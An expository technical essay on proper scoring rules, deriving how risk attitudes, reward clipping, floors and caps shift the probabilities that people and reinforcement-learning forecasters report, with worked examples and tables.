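# How risk attitudes, reward clipping and risk-sensitive training distort probabilities reported under proper scoring rules

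## What proper scoring rules assume about the agent being scored

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a forecaster's stated probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, economists use them to pay volunteers who state their beliefs in experiments, and machine-learning developers use them as a reward in training. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest average score can do no better than to state the probability she actually holds. This guarantee doesn't cover a person who dislikes gambling or a learning system whose rewards engineers have capped or rescaled before it learns from them, because each in effect maximizes something other than the average score. Either may do better by reporting a probability different from the one it holds, and the size of the difference depends on what it maximizes instead.

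### Beliefs, reports and scores

Take an event that either happens (x = 1) or does not (x = 0). The agent's belief p is the probability she privately gives to the event, and her report r is the probability she states. Once the outcome is in, she receives S(r, x), where a higher score is better. Before the outcome she faces a gamble: S(r, 1) with probability p and S(r, 0) with probability 1 − p. Its average, the expected score, is

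p S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if reporting r = p maximizes the forecaster's expected score for every belief p, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Suppose a rule gives a score of 1 when the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.75 then expects a score of 0.75 from any report above 0.5. The rule is proper because her true belief is always among her best reports, but it gives her no reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.6 or 0.99.

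The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, here scaled to run from 0 to 1: S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)². The proof takes two lines. The expected score is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term contains r, and it lowers the average score whenever r differs from p. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers the average score by 0.01, and misreporting by 0.05 lowers it by 0.0025.

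A scoring rule can seem natural without being proper. One example scores the forecaster by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is r if she reports probability r and the event occurs, and 1 − r if it does not. If she believes the probability is 0.75, reporting 0.75 gives an expected score of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, while reporting 1 gives 0.75, so she does best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same fault in this "linear score" for forecasts of continuous quantities, and note its intuitive appeal.

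Taking the logarithm of that payment gives the log score, which is log r if the event occurs and log(1 − r) if it does not. Its average, p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r), has slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) in r, which is zero only at r = p, so the log score is strictly proper too. Unlike the quadratic score, it has no lower bound. A forecaster who reports 0 for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and a report of 0.001 scores about −6.9 in natural logarithms. Engineers who use the log score as a reward therefore have a practical reason to clip very low scores.

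### Savage's tangent lines

The statistician Leonard Savage gave a picture in 1971 that covers every proper rule at once. Fix one report r and plot its expected score against the belief p. The plot is a straight line that runs from S(r, 0) at p = 0 to S(r, 1) at p = 1. Every report has such a line, and an agent with belief p does best with whichever line is highest at p. Call that greatest height G(p). The upper edge of a collection of straight lines always curves upward (it is convex), and if the truth is always a best report, the line for report r must touch the edge at p = r. A proper rule is thus a convex curve together with its tangent lines. The construction also runs the other way: pick a convex curve G with slope G′, and the payments

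S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

form a proper rule, strictly proper when the curve has no straight stretches. For the quadratic score G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a shallow bowl with height 1 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle. For the log score G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is the negative of Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

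The two payments differ by S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = G′(r), so the slope of G at the report is the agent's stake in the event. A strictly convex G has zero slope at one point at most, so a strictly proper rule of this kind can offer a sure payment for at most one report. Under the quadratic and log scores, that report is 0.5. Any other report is a bet on or against the event, and the stake grows as the report moves away from 0.5. The rule can distinguish beliefs because each report has a different slope, but those slopes also expose an honest forecaster to risk.

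### Where the theory came from

The subject began in weather forecasting, where Brier (1950) warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters may find it easier to study how a forecast affects their score than to study the weather, and so drift into "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed scoring forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, summed over the possible classes of weather and averaged over the forecasts, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would have scored 0.42 by saying 30 percent every time, and 0.44 by saying 20 percent. When the U.S. Weather Bureau tried the score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, some of its forecasters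 objected at first. Brier attributed this partly to misunderstanding and partly to their dismay at how seldom they could forecast rain with any confidence.

I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. In 1956 John McCarthy published a general description of proper rules for events with finitely many outcomes in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971) extended his result to probability densities, and in the same year Savage made the rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, according to Gneiting and Raftery. The rules spread through meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s (*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, 2025). Gneiting and Raftery later proved the characterization for general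 outcome spaces, and the 2007 journal version of their report has become the usual reference.

*Nonlinear Utility and the Probability Score* (Winkler and Murphy, 1970) showed that when a forecaster's utility is not linear in the score, a risk-averse forecaster shifts reports away from 0 and 1, and a risk-seeking one shifts them toward 0 and 1.

### Where risk neutrality enters

An agent is risk neutral if she values a gamble at its average payment, risk averse if she values it at less than that, and risk seeking if she values it at more. The definition of a proper rule compares average scores, so it assumes the agent is risk neutral.

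*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how risk aversion can distort a report, using the example of an investor who pays an analyst for the probability that a project will succeed. The payment is 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The analyst believes the probability is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 pays her 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, an average of 81.25, while reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A risk-neutral analyst reports 0.75 because it pays 6.25 more on average. An analyst who is risk-averse enough prefers to report 0.5, because reporting 0.75 carries a one-in-four chance of receiving 31.25 less than the certain 75. The investor then gets a lower probability than the one the analyst believes.

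Economists describe an agent's attitude to risk with a utility function u, and assume that she maximizes the average of u(payment) instead of the average payment. A risk-averse agent has a concave u, so each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Liu and Saona use exponential utility, u(s) = −exp(−θs), in which θ measures risk aversion and risk neutrality is the limit as θ falls to zero. With payments rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the agent prefers the sure 0.75 to the honest gamble once θ exceeds about 2.3.

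Milder caution also distorts the report, because the analyst can choose numbers between 0.5 and 0.75. If she says 0.7, she receives 91 or 51, an average of 81. That is a quarter of a point less than the truthful report of 0.75 would average, but the gap between her good and bad outcomes narrows from 50 points to 40. Near the truth, the loss in average score grows with the square of the misreport, while the reduction in risk grows in proportion to it. A small enough misreport toward 0.5 therefore reduces her risk with almost no loss in average score, and any risk-averse analyst with a smooth utility function will make one. How far she moves from the truth depends on the curvature of her utility.

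These problems are not limited to the quadratic score. *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, characterizes paid elicitation in general as presenting people with risky choices. A risk-averse person's report can therefore reflect both their belief and their dislike of risk. A report of 0.7 might come from a risk-neutral person who believes the probability is 0.7 or from a risk-averse person who believes it is 0.75, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the payment rule alone.

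### What a reinforcement learner maximizes

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and then making the actions that earned reward more likely. The system follows a policy, a rule with adjustable parameters w that assigns a probability π(a) to each possible action a. For a language model that makes forecasts, an action is a written answer containing a report r. When the outcome is known, the training program computes a reward R, such as the quadratic score of that report.

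Training changes w so as to raise the expected reward. The usual way to do so is policy gradient, which estimates the direction of improvement from sampled answers:

gradient of expected reward = average of A × (gradient of log π(a)).

Here A is the advantage, the reward of the sampled answer minus a baseline such as the average reward on that question. Training makes an answer more probable if it beat the baseline and less probable if it fell short, in proportion to the size of its advantage. Because training maximizes average reward, the learner is risk neutral by construction. It has no private belief to consult, so p instead means how often the event occurs among all the cases that the model cannot tell apart. If the reward is a strictly proper score, the report that maximizes average reward is that frequency.

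Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with 0.75 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and the event occurs in three cases out of four. Under a quadratic score scaled from 0 to 1, the average reward is about 0.781, which serves as the baseline. The answer 0.5 always earns 0.75, so its advantage is always −0.031. The answer 0.75 has an advantage of +0.156 when the event occurs and −0.344 when it does not, for a weighted average of +0.031. Over many updates, training therefore favors the honest answer, 0.75. But this average is small compared with the gains and losses that produce it, so anything that shrinks the frequent gains more than the rare losses can reverse the result.

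Training programs can change a score in many ways before using it to update the learner's parameters. Engineers commonly clip rewards to a fixed range, divide them by their standard deviation to keep update sizes steady, or add a separate reward for some other quality of the answer. The learner maximizes the reward that results from these changes, whatever the original scoring formula.

Replacing S(r, x) with c(x) + bS(r, x), where b is a positive constant and c may depend on the outcome but not on the report, leaves the best report unchanged, because the expected reward becomes a constant plus b times the old expected score. Subtracting a baseline that ignores the sampled answer is a change of this kind, and so is multiplying every reward by ten. A multiplier that varies with the report or the outcome can change the best report, and so can a nonlinear transformation such as a cap. Capping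 the rewards in the example above at 0.85 would lower the honest answer's average to 0.747, just under the guaranteed 0.75.

Meteorologists encountered a similar problem decades ago. To compare forecasters who work in different climates, they use a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast (typically the long-run local average) by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The divisor depends on the weather that occurred, so it weights some outcomes more heavily than others. Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier skill score the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A training step that divides by a spread computed from a handful of sampled answers may use too few samples for that gain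 to become negligible.

### What derivations, experiments and training runs can establish

A derivation assumes an objective, such as exponential utility or a capped score, and works out the report that maximizes it. The result is exact for any agent with that objective, human or machine, but it does not show that a given agent has the objective or will find the maximum. An agent may miss the maximum because the quadratic score is nearly flat around the truth. In the investor's example, the analyst loses only a quarter of a point out of a hundred when she is off by 0.05, which many people would not notice.

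Finding out how people report probabilities in practice requires paid experiments. To measure a misreport, experimenters need to know the participant's belief, so they usually ask about events with known odds, such as draws from an urn of stated composition. They can then see the gap between the odds and the report, but its cause is harder to identify. Participants may dislike risk, treat a stated 0.75 as some other number, misunderstand the payment table or round their answers.

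Training runs show how a learner ends up behaving under a real reward pipeline, including effects that a derivation may leave out. But the outcome also depends on sampling noise, the learning rate, the length of training and the model's ability. Researchers usually judge the result by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model can be badly calibrated because its reward favours a false report or because it has not yet learned to give the true one. To tell these causes apart, researchers need two runs that differ only in the reward step, or a task in which they set the true probabilities.

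## Derivations: how risk aversion bends a reported probability

A single equation gives a risk-averse forecaster's best report under any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule and any smooth utility function. Only the payoffs in the equation differ between the quadratic and log scores.

### The equation for the best report

An agent with belief p and utility function u chooses her report r to maximize her expected utility,

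p u(S(r, 1)) + (1 − p) u(S(r, 0)).

At the best report a small change in r neither helps nor hurts, so the slope of this expression is zero:

p u′(S(r, 1)) S′(r, 1) + (1 − p) u′(S(r, 0)) S′(r, 0) = 0.

Here u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more payment, and S′ is the rate at which a payment changes as the report rises. Differentiating Savage's two formulas gives S′(r, 1) = (1 − r)G″(r) and S′(r, 0) = −rG″(r), where G″ measures how sharply the curve G bends at r. So under any proper rule, a slight rise in the report increases S(r, 1) and decreases S(r, 0) in the ratio 1 − r to r. Healy stresses this fixed ratio in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, and Tsakas (2021) derives it in *Identification of misreported beliefs* without assuming that the payments are smooth.

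With these rates in the equation, G″ cancels and leaves

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(S(r, 1)) / u′(S(r, 0))].

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In the equation, the reported odds equal the believed odds times a ratio of marginal utilities. A risk-neutral agent has the same marginal utility at every payment, so her ratio is 1 and she reports p.

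### Which way the report moves

Suppose u is concave, so that marginal utility falls as the payment rises. If a report pays more when the event happens, the ratio is below 1 and the reported odds are lower than the believed odds. If it pays more when the event does not happen, the ratio is above 1 and the reported odds are higher. In both cases the agent's report lies between her belief and the report at which both outcomes pay the same. A convex u reverses the inequalities and pushes her report away from the equal-payment report.

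A symmetric rule treats "yes" and "no" alike, so a report of 0.5 earns the same payment whichever occurs. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that under any smooth, symmetric, strictly proper rule, a risk-averse agent with a belief between 0.5 and 1 reports a probability strictly between 0.5 and that belief. They also prove that if one agent's coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, is higher than another's at every payment, the more risk-averse agent's report is closer to 0.5 for every belief except 0, 0.5 and 1.

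### Exponential utility and the quadratic score

To say how far the report moves, one has to choose a utility function. Exponential utility has u′(s) proportional to exp(−θs), so the ratio of marginal utilities depends only on the difference between the two payments. That difference is G′(r), the agent's stake in the event. Taking logarithms of the equation gives

logit r + θG′(r) = logit p,

where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)] is the logarithm of the odds. On this scale the misreport is simply θ times the stake.

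For the quadratic score, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = 2r − 1, so the best report solves

logit r + θ(2r − 1) = logit p.

The equation has no closed-form solution for r, but it is easy to solve numerically. For a belief of 0.75, the report is about 0.68 at θ = 1 and 0.64 at θ = 2.

The same formula shows that risk aversion pulls reports toward the one that guarantees a sure payment, which need not be 0.5. Healy's slides include a proper rule with G(p) = (1 + p²)/2, which he designed to pay in chances of winning a prize. Its stake is G′(r) = r, so the two payments are equal only at a report of 0. If an experimenter paid the same amounts in money, risk-averse people would understate every probability. At θ = 1, a belief of 0.3 becomes a report of 0.25 under this rule but 0.36 under the quadratic score.

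Other utility functions can distort the report much more. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a forecaster with quadratic utility and a belief of 0.9 should lower her report by 0.26.

### The log score

The log score has a stake of log r − log(1 − r), which is logit r itself. The equation collapses to (1 + θ) logit r = logit p, and for any number of outcomes the solution is

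r_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+θ)).

The agent raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At θ = 1 the power is one half, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and she reports a belief of 0.9 as 0.75.

| Belief | Quadratic, θ = 1 | Quadratic, θ = 2 | Log, θ = 1 | Log, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
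| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

With the unscaled formulas used in the table, the log score distorts the report more than the quadratic score in every row, especially for extreme beliefs. This is because its stake grows without limit as the report nears 0 or 1, while the quadratic stake never exceeds 1. But the effect of a given θ depends on the size of the payments, so the comparison changes if either score is rescaled. Bickel rescales the rules so that both give the same score for a correct report of certainty and the same score for a report of even odds. For a yes/no event, this multiplies the quadratic score by 4 and the log score by about 1.44.

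That rescaling reverses which score has the smaller peak misreport. When θ is small, the misreport is roughly θp(1 − p)G′(p), which peaks at about 0.096θ for the quadratic score and 0.224θ for the log score. Multiplying by Bickel's factors changes these peaks to 0.38θ and 0.32θ. Bickel finds numerically, with exponential utility, that the log score has the smallest peak misreport over a wide range of settings, ahead of the quadratic score and the spherical score (the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by the length of the report as a vector). He also notes that the ranking changes under some scalings. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper scoring rules with general preferences*, conclude instead that the quadratic score minimizes deviations from the truth for agents with constant absolute or constant relative risk aversion. The two results need not conflict, since each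 depends on how the scores are made comparable.

Bickel's main point is that the distortion is often modest. In his scaled examples, the largest misreport is about 0.20 when the agent's risk tolerance, 1/θ, equals the difference between the payments for certainty and for even odds. The largest misreport stays below 0.04 when the tolerance is ten times that difference.

### Risk seekers

An agent with negative θ is risk seeking, and her utility function, exp(|θ|s), rises more and more steeply with the payment s. Under the log score with θ = −0.5, the power 1/(1 + θ) equals 2, so an agent who believes 0.9 reports about 0.988. The power grows without bound as θ falls to −1. At θ = −1, the utility of the log score is exp(log r) = r, which is the improper linear score, so the agent's best report puts all the probability on the most likely outcome. The same is true for any θ below −1.

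Under the quadratic score the report never reaches certainty, but it can jump. As long as θ is above −2, the best report moves smoothly with the belief. At θ = −1, a belief of 0.75 becomes a report of 0.86. Below −2, an agent whose belief is 0.5 has two equally good best reports, one on each side of 0.5. At θ = −3 they are about 0.07 and 0.93, and a tiny change in belief around 0.5 flips the report from one side to the other. The first-order condition still holds at 0.5, but reporting 0.5 is now worse than any nearby report.

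### More than two outcomes

With several outcomes, the report for outcome i is proportional to p_i times the marginal utility of the payment for that outcome. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that this compresses ratios: if the agent thinks outcome i is more likely than outcome j, the report keeps that order but r_i/r_j is closer to 1 than p_i/p_j. An individual probability can still move past the uniform value. In their example, the beliefs are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65, the score is logarithmic and θ = 1, and the report is about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51. The first probability rises from below one third to above it because it receives part of the probability taken from the most likely outcome.

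This can mislead whoever uses the reports. Suppose a project pays off in the first two of three possible outcomes and fails in the third. A forecaster who thinks all three are equally likely reports so honestly, giving the project a 0.67 chance of paying off. If she instead believed the probabilities were 0.68, 0 and 0.32, she would think the project slightly more likely to pay off, but with a log score and θ = 1 she would report 0.59, 0 and 0.41. A firm that took the reports at face value would prefer the project in the first case, even though she thinks it less likely to pay off there. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that such reversals exist for any utility function and proper rule that meet their conditions. They cannot occur with a yes/no event, where a higher belief always produces a higher report.

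The distortion also depends on how the experimenter divides up the possible outcomes. A risk-averse person who finds three outcomes equally likely reports her true beliefs when asked about all three, but distorts her answer when asked only whether the first will happen. If her beliefs are instead one half, one quarter and one quarter, she answers truthfully when asked only about the first outcome and distorts her answer when asked about all three. Under the log score with θ = 1, she reports 0.41 for the first outcome in both distorted cases, although her belief is one third in the first case and one half in the second.

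Risk aversion may cause less distortion in forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as next year's inflation. In *Scoring Rules for Subjective Probability Distributions*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2012) find that at plausible levels of risk aversion an experimenter can recover most important features of a person's whole distribution without correcting for risk attitudes.

### Working back to the belief

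An experimenter who knows θ can undo the distortion exactly, but only if the agent has exponential utility and chooses the report that maximizes its expected value. Under the quadratic score she adds θ(2r − 1) to the logit of the report, and under the log score she raises each reported probability to the power 1 + θ and rescales them to sum to 1. Measuring θ for each person also introduces error.

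Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose a correction for an experimenter who knows how risk aversion varies across a population but not any one person's θ. She converts each report back to a belief under every possible θ, averages those beliefs, weighted by how common each θ is, and then averages over people. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller state that the result converges to the population's mean belief as the group grows, but a simple case contradicts this. Suppose everyone believes an event has probability 0.9 and is scored with the log score. Half have θ = 0 and report 0.9, and half have θ = 1 and report 0.75. The procedure converts these reports to 0.944 and 0.825, which average 0.884. That is much closer to 0.9 than the raw average of 0.825, but a larger group would not close the gap.

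### Smaller stakes

Multiplying every payment by a constant k multiplies the stake G′ by k. For an agent with exponential utility, this has the same effect as multiplying θ by k, as Liu and Saona's remark about changing the unit of money implies. Smaller payments therefore bring the agent's report closer to its belief. At θ = 2, an agent with a belief of 0.75 reports 0.64 under the full quadratic score and 0.73 if the experimenter divides all payments by ten. Healy credits Savage with suggesting small payments for this reason, and Bickel cites a 1973 experiment in which steeper payments tended to lower the probability people gave to the most likely answer.

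Smaller payments also give people less reason to think. Dividing payments by ten divides the penalty for a small error by ten, and under the quadratic score that penalty is already small. A forecaster might not make the effort to tell 0.7 from 0.8.

Whether small stakes help also depends on the utility function. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that raising the stakes increases the distortion if relative risk aversion (the payment multiplied by −u″/u′) rises with the payment, as it does for exponential utility. If relative risk aversion is constant, the stakes make no difference. An agent whose utility is the square root of the payment reports a belief of 0.75 as about 0.69 under the quadratic score, whether the maximum payment is a dollar or a million dollars. This holds only if she judges the payment separately from the rest of her wealth. If she adds it to her savings, a small payment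 hardly changes her marginal utility, so she reports close to 0.75. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also show that adding a fixed sum to every payment reduces the distortion when absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′) falls as people get richer, and changes nothing under exponential utility.

### A dual description, and a bound on misreports

The derivations so far start from the agent's choice of report. Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, show that one can find the same report by solving a different problem, which is often easier. For exponential utility, the best report is the r that minimizes

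G(r) + (1/θ) × [r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The term in square brackets is relative entropy, which measures how far r departs from p and is zero only when they are equal. G, the expected score from honest reporting, is lowest at 0.5 for a symmetric rule. The report is therefore a compromise between the agent's belief and the forecast where G is lowest, and a larger θ moves it closer to that forecast. Setting the expression's derivative with respect to r to zero gives back logit r + θG′(r) = logit p.

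Their general theorem uses an imaginary market. For each possible report r, let a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens cost r dollars, let the opposite ticket cost 1 − r, and give the agent G(r) dollars to spend. Tickets that reproduce the scoring rule's payments for r cost exactly G(r), so she can always afford them. Let r* be the report that maximizes her utility under the scoring rule. In the market with prices r*, she can do no better than the payments for r*. In a market with any other prices, properness makes those payments cost less than her budget, so she could buy them, spend the remaining money and end up better off. Her best report is therefore the r at which the most utility she can buy is lowest.

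This argument assumes only that the agent likes more money, has continuous preferences and never prefers both of two gambles to a blend of them. She need not hold a single probability. Some people who cannot settle on one judge each bet by its worst case within a range of probabilities (the tail average CVaR works in a similar way). Chambers and colleagues show that such an agent reports the probability in her range at which G is lowest. Under the quadratic score, someone whose range runs from 0.6 to 0.8 reports 0.6, and someone whose range runs from 0.4 to 0.7 reports 0.5. Neither is risk averse in the usual sense, but both flatten their reports. An experimenter who saw only the 0.5 could not tell whether the person was undecided or firmly believed the odds were even.

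Chambers and colleagues then use the dual form to prove that small stakes limit misreporting. For any proper rule in their setting, any tolerance and any ceiling on θ, payments can be shrunk until no agent with θ below the ceiling misreports by more than the tolerance, whatever her belief. They show that the relative entropy between report and belief goes to zero uniformly across beliefs as payments shrink. By a standard inequality, the difference between the reported and believed probabilities is then small too.

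For the quadratic score, the misreport never exceeds about 0.096kθ, so if θ is at most 2, dividing payments by 20 keeps every misreport under 0.01. Suppose the original rule paid up to $20 and θ is defined for payments counted in units of $20. The new rule then pays up to $1, and a careless error of 0.1 costs the forecaster one cent on average. The theorem assumes that she will make the effort to avoid losing that cent. If payments are zero, every report is equally good, and Chambers and colleagues note that truth-telling is then no longer the only best choice.

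### Which transformations keep a score proper

A training program that replaces the score S with some function u(S) before a learner maximizes its average puts the learner in the position of an agent with utility u. The first-order condition then shows which functions are harmless. For the learner to report r = p at every belief, the ratio of marginal utilities must equal 1 everywhere:

u′(S(r, 1)) = u′(S(r, 0)) for every r.

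Increasing affine functions, which only shift and rescale the score, satisfy this condition because their slope is constant. A strictly concave or strictly convex u fails it under any symmetric, strictly proper rule, because the slope of u differs between any two different payments and the two payments differ at every report except 0.5.

Some non-affine functions also work. The function u(s) = log(1 − √(1 − s)) turns the quadratic score of a yes/no forecast into its log score, and both are proper. At the payments 1 − (1 − r)² and 1 − r², its slope is 1/[2r(1 − r)] in both cases, as the condition requires. The slopes can match because u is concave below 0.75, the quadratic score's payment for a report of 0.5, and convex above it, and any other report has one possible payment on each side of 0.75. The same construction connects any two smooth, symmetric, strictly proper rules for a yes/no event.

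With three or more outcomes, this no longer works for the quadratic or log score. The payments for two of the outcomes can then vary independently, so u would need to have the same slope at every pair of nearby payments, which is true only if u is affine.

An experimenter who knows an agent's u can cancel its effect by building the inverse of u into the payments, but no rule with finely graded payments is proper for every agent. Liu and Saona show that under any rule that is proper for every positive θ, reports other than 0 or 1 either don't affect the payment or earn a fixed higher amount when the outcome reported as likelier occurs and a fixed lower amount when it doesn't. Such a rule is little more than a bet on the likelier outcome, so an experimenter can learn at most whether a belief is above or below 0.5.

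A multiplier that depends on the outcome distorts reports even without curvature in utility. If a program multiplies the score by w₁ when the event happens and by w₀ when it does not, the best odds to report are the believed odds times w₁/w₀. Tsakas derives a formula of the same form for people who care about the event itself, such as a voter who values a prize more if her candidate wins. If she values it one and a half times as much in that case and thinks the race is even, she reports a 0.6 probability that her candidate wins. Unlike risk aversion, such a multiplier shifts reports in the same direction whatever the belief.

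## Derivations: what clipping a score does to the best report

People who train and grade forecasters use the word "clipping" for three different operations. Reward clipping replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. A floored score has only the lower limit. Clamping the report changes the stated probability before the score is computed, for example by raising 0.0002 to 0.001. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, clips a ratio, which is the probability that the updated model gives to a sampled answer divided by the probability the model gave it when it produced the answer. Once that ratio has moved by a set fraction, often 20 percent, in the direction that the advantage favors, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. This keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. It doesn't change the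 rewards, so the same report still earns the highest average reward.

Clipping the reward and clamping the report both change the forecaster's reward. Their effects on the best report differ sharply, even when the two methods give almost the same rewards.

### A floor under the log score

A program that floors the log score gives a score of log max(r, ε) if the event happens and log max(1 − r, ε) if it does not.

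*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a language model to search a news archive and forecast events, gives a short proof that this score is improper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability p below ε. If the event happens, she earns log ε whether she reported p or 0, because both reports are under the floor. If it does not happen, the honest report earns log(1 − p), which is slightly negative, and a report of 0 earns 0. So reporting 0 is never worse and is usually better. Her average gain from reporting 0 instead of p is −(1 − p) log(1 − p), which is close to p.

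Beliefs somewhat above the floor are affected too. For reports between ε and 1 − ε the floor never applies, so the best report in that range is p, as under the ordinary log score. Among reports below ε, the best is 0, since lowering the report costs nothing if the event happens and earns a little if it doesn't. For an event she thinks less likely than not, the forecaster therefore has two candidates to compare:

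- reporting p earns p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average;
- reporting 0 earns p log ε.

The expected scores from reporting p and reporting 0 are equal when ε = p(1 − p)^((1−p)/p). For small p the second factor is close to 1/e, so the best report switches from p to 0 when p falls below about 2.7 times the floor ε. With a floor of 0.1 percent, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.28 percent reports that number, and one who believes it is 0.26 percent reports 0.

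| Floor ε | Lowest possible reward | Beliefs best reported as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.9 | below 0.27% |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | below 2.7% |
| 0.05 | −3.0 | below 12.7% |
| 0.10 | −2.3 | below 23.9% |
| 0.25 | −1.4 | below 50% |

The same bands apply at the top of the scale, where the best report for a high belief is 1. At ε = 1/4 the top and bottom bands meet at a belief of 1/2. A forecaster with that belief has an expected score of −0.693 whether they report 1/2, 0 or 1. For any other belief short of certainty, reporting the likelier outcome as certain gives a strictly higher expected score than reporting the belief itself.

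The first-order condition for the best report would miss most of this. A floor has slope 0 below ε and slope 1 above it, so the condition correctly gives a report of 0 for a belief below ε. For a belief just above ε, the condition holds at the truth, but the truth is only a local peak. The higher peak is at 0, and finding it requires comparing the two peaks directly. A learner whose sampled answers all lie close to the truth might never find it.

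With a floor of 0.001, the expected gain from misreporting on a yes/no question is also tiny, at most about 0.001, but it can be much larger when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a forecaster gives the favorite in a contest a 90 percent chance and each of 50 outsiders 0.2 percent. Her expected score is −0.716 if she reports honestly and 0.1 × log 0.001 = −0.691 if she claims that the favorite is certain to win, so the false report is better. She drops each outsider for the same reason she would drop a single unlikely event, but together the outsiders hold a tenth of her probability. If she were asked only whether the favorite will win, she would report 90 percent.

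### The range from −1 to 1

Designers of agents that play Atari video games made it common to clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1. The log score is never positive, so only the lower limit affects it. That limit puts a floor at ε = 1/e, or about 0.37, which is well above 1/4, so certainty is the best report for every belief. A forecaster who believes 0.8 averages −0.379 if she reports 0.8 and −0.2 if she reports 1.

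A fully confident report earns 0 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average reward is the forecaster's accuracy minus one. A model trained on this reward has an incentive to pick the likelier outcome and state it with full confidence.

Clipping can change the best report even under the quadratic score, which is bounded, depending on which version the program uses. In Brier's original version, the loss for a yes/no question is 2(r − x)², which runs from 0 to 2, so clipping the reward to the range from −1 to 1 caps the loss at 1. At a belief of 0.8, the honest report has a loss of 0.08 if the event happens and 1 instead of 1.28 if it does not. Its average loss is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.264. Reporting certainty has a loss of 0 or 1, which averages 0.20 and is therefore better than the honest report. Without the cap, the honest report would have the lower average loss, 0.32 compared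 with 0.40.

Here too, reporting certainty is at least as good as reporting the truth for every belief, with a tie only at 0.5. But many programs compute the loss for a yes/no question as (r − x)², which never exceeds 1. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 then changes nothing, and the honest report is still the best one. A Brier score described as "clipped at 1" may therefore reward either certainty or honesty, depending on which formula was used.

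A milder cap distorts a smaller range of beliefs. If the program caps the loss (r − x)² at some value c between 0.5 and 1, a forecaster does best to report any belief above c as 1, any belief below 1 − c as 0, and any belief between those limits truthfully. With c = 0.9, she reports a belief of 0.92 as 1 and a belief of 0.88 as 0.88.

Rescaling a score affects the best report only if the score is then clipped. Dividing the log score by ten before clipping it to the same range lowers the floor from 0.37 to about 0.000045, and the best report jumps to 0 only for beliefs below about 0.012 percent.

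### Ceilings and clamped reports

A floor raises the worst scores, so it acts like a convex utility function and pushes reports toward 0 or 1. A ceiling lowers the best scores, so it acts like a concave utility function and pulls reports toward 0.5. In the earlier example of a quadratic score capped at 0.85, an honest report of 0.75 averaged 0.747, while a report of 0.5 always scored 0.75. Under this cap, raising the report above about 0.61 doesn't increase the score if the event happens and lowers it if the event doesn't. The best report for every belief above 0.61 is therefore 0.61, which averages 0.794 for a belief of 0.75. Beliefs between 0.39 and 0.61 are still reported honestly.

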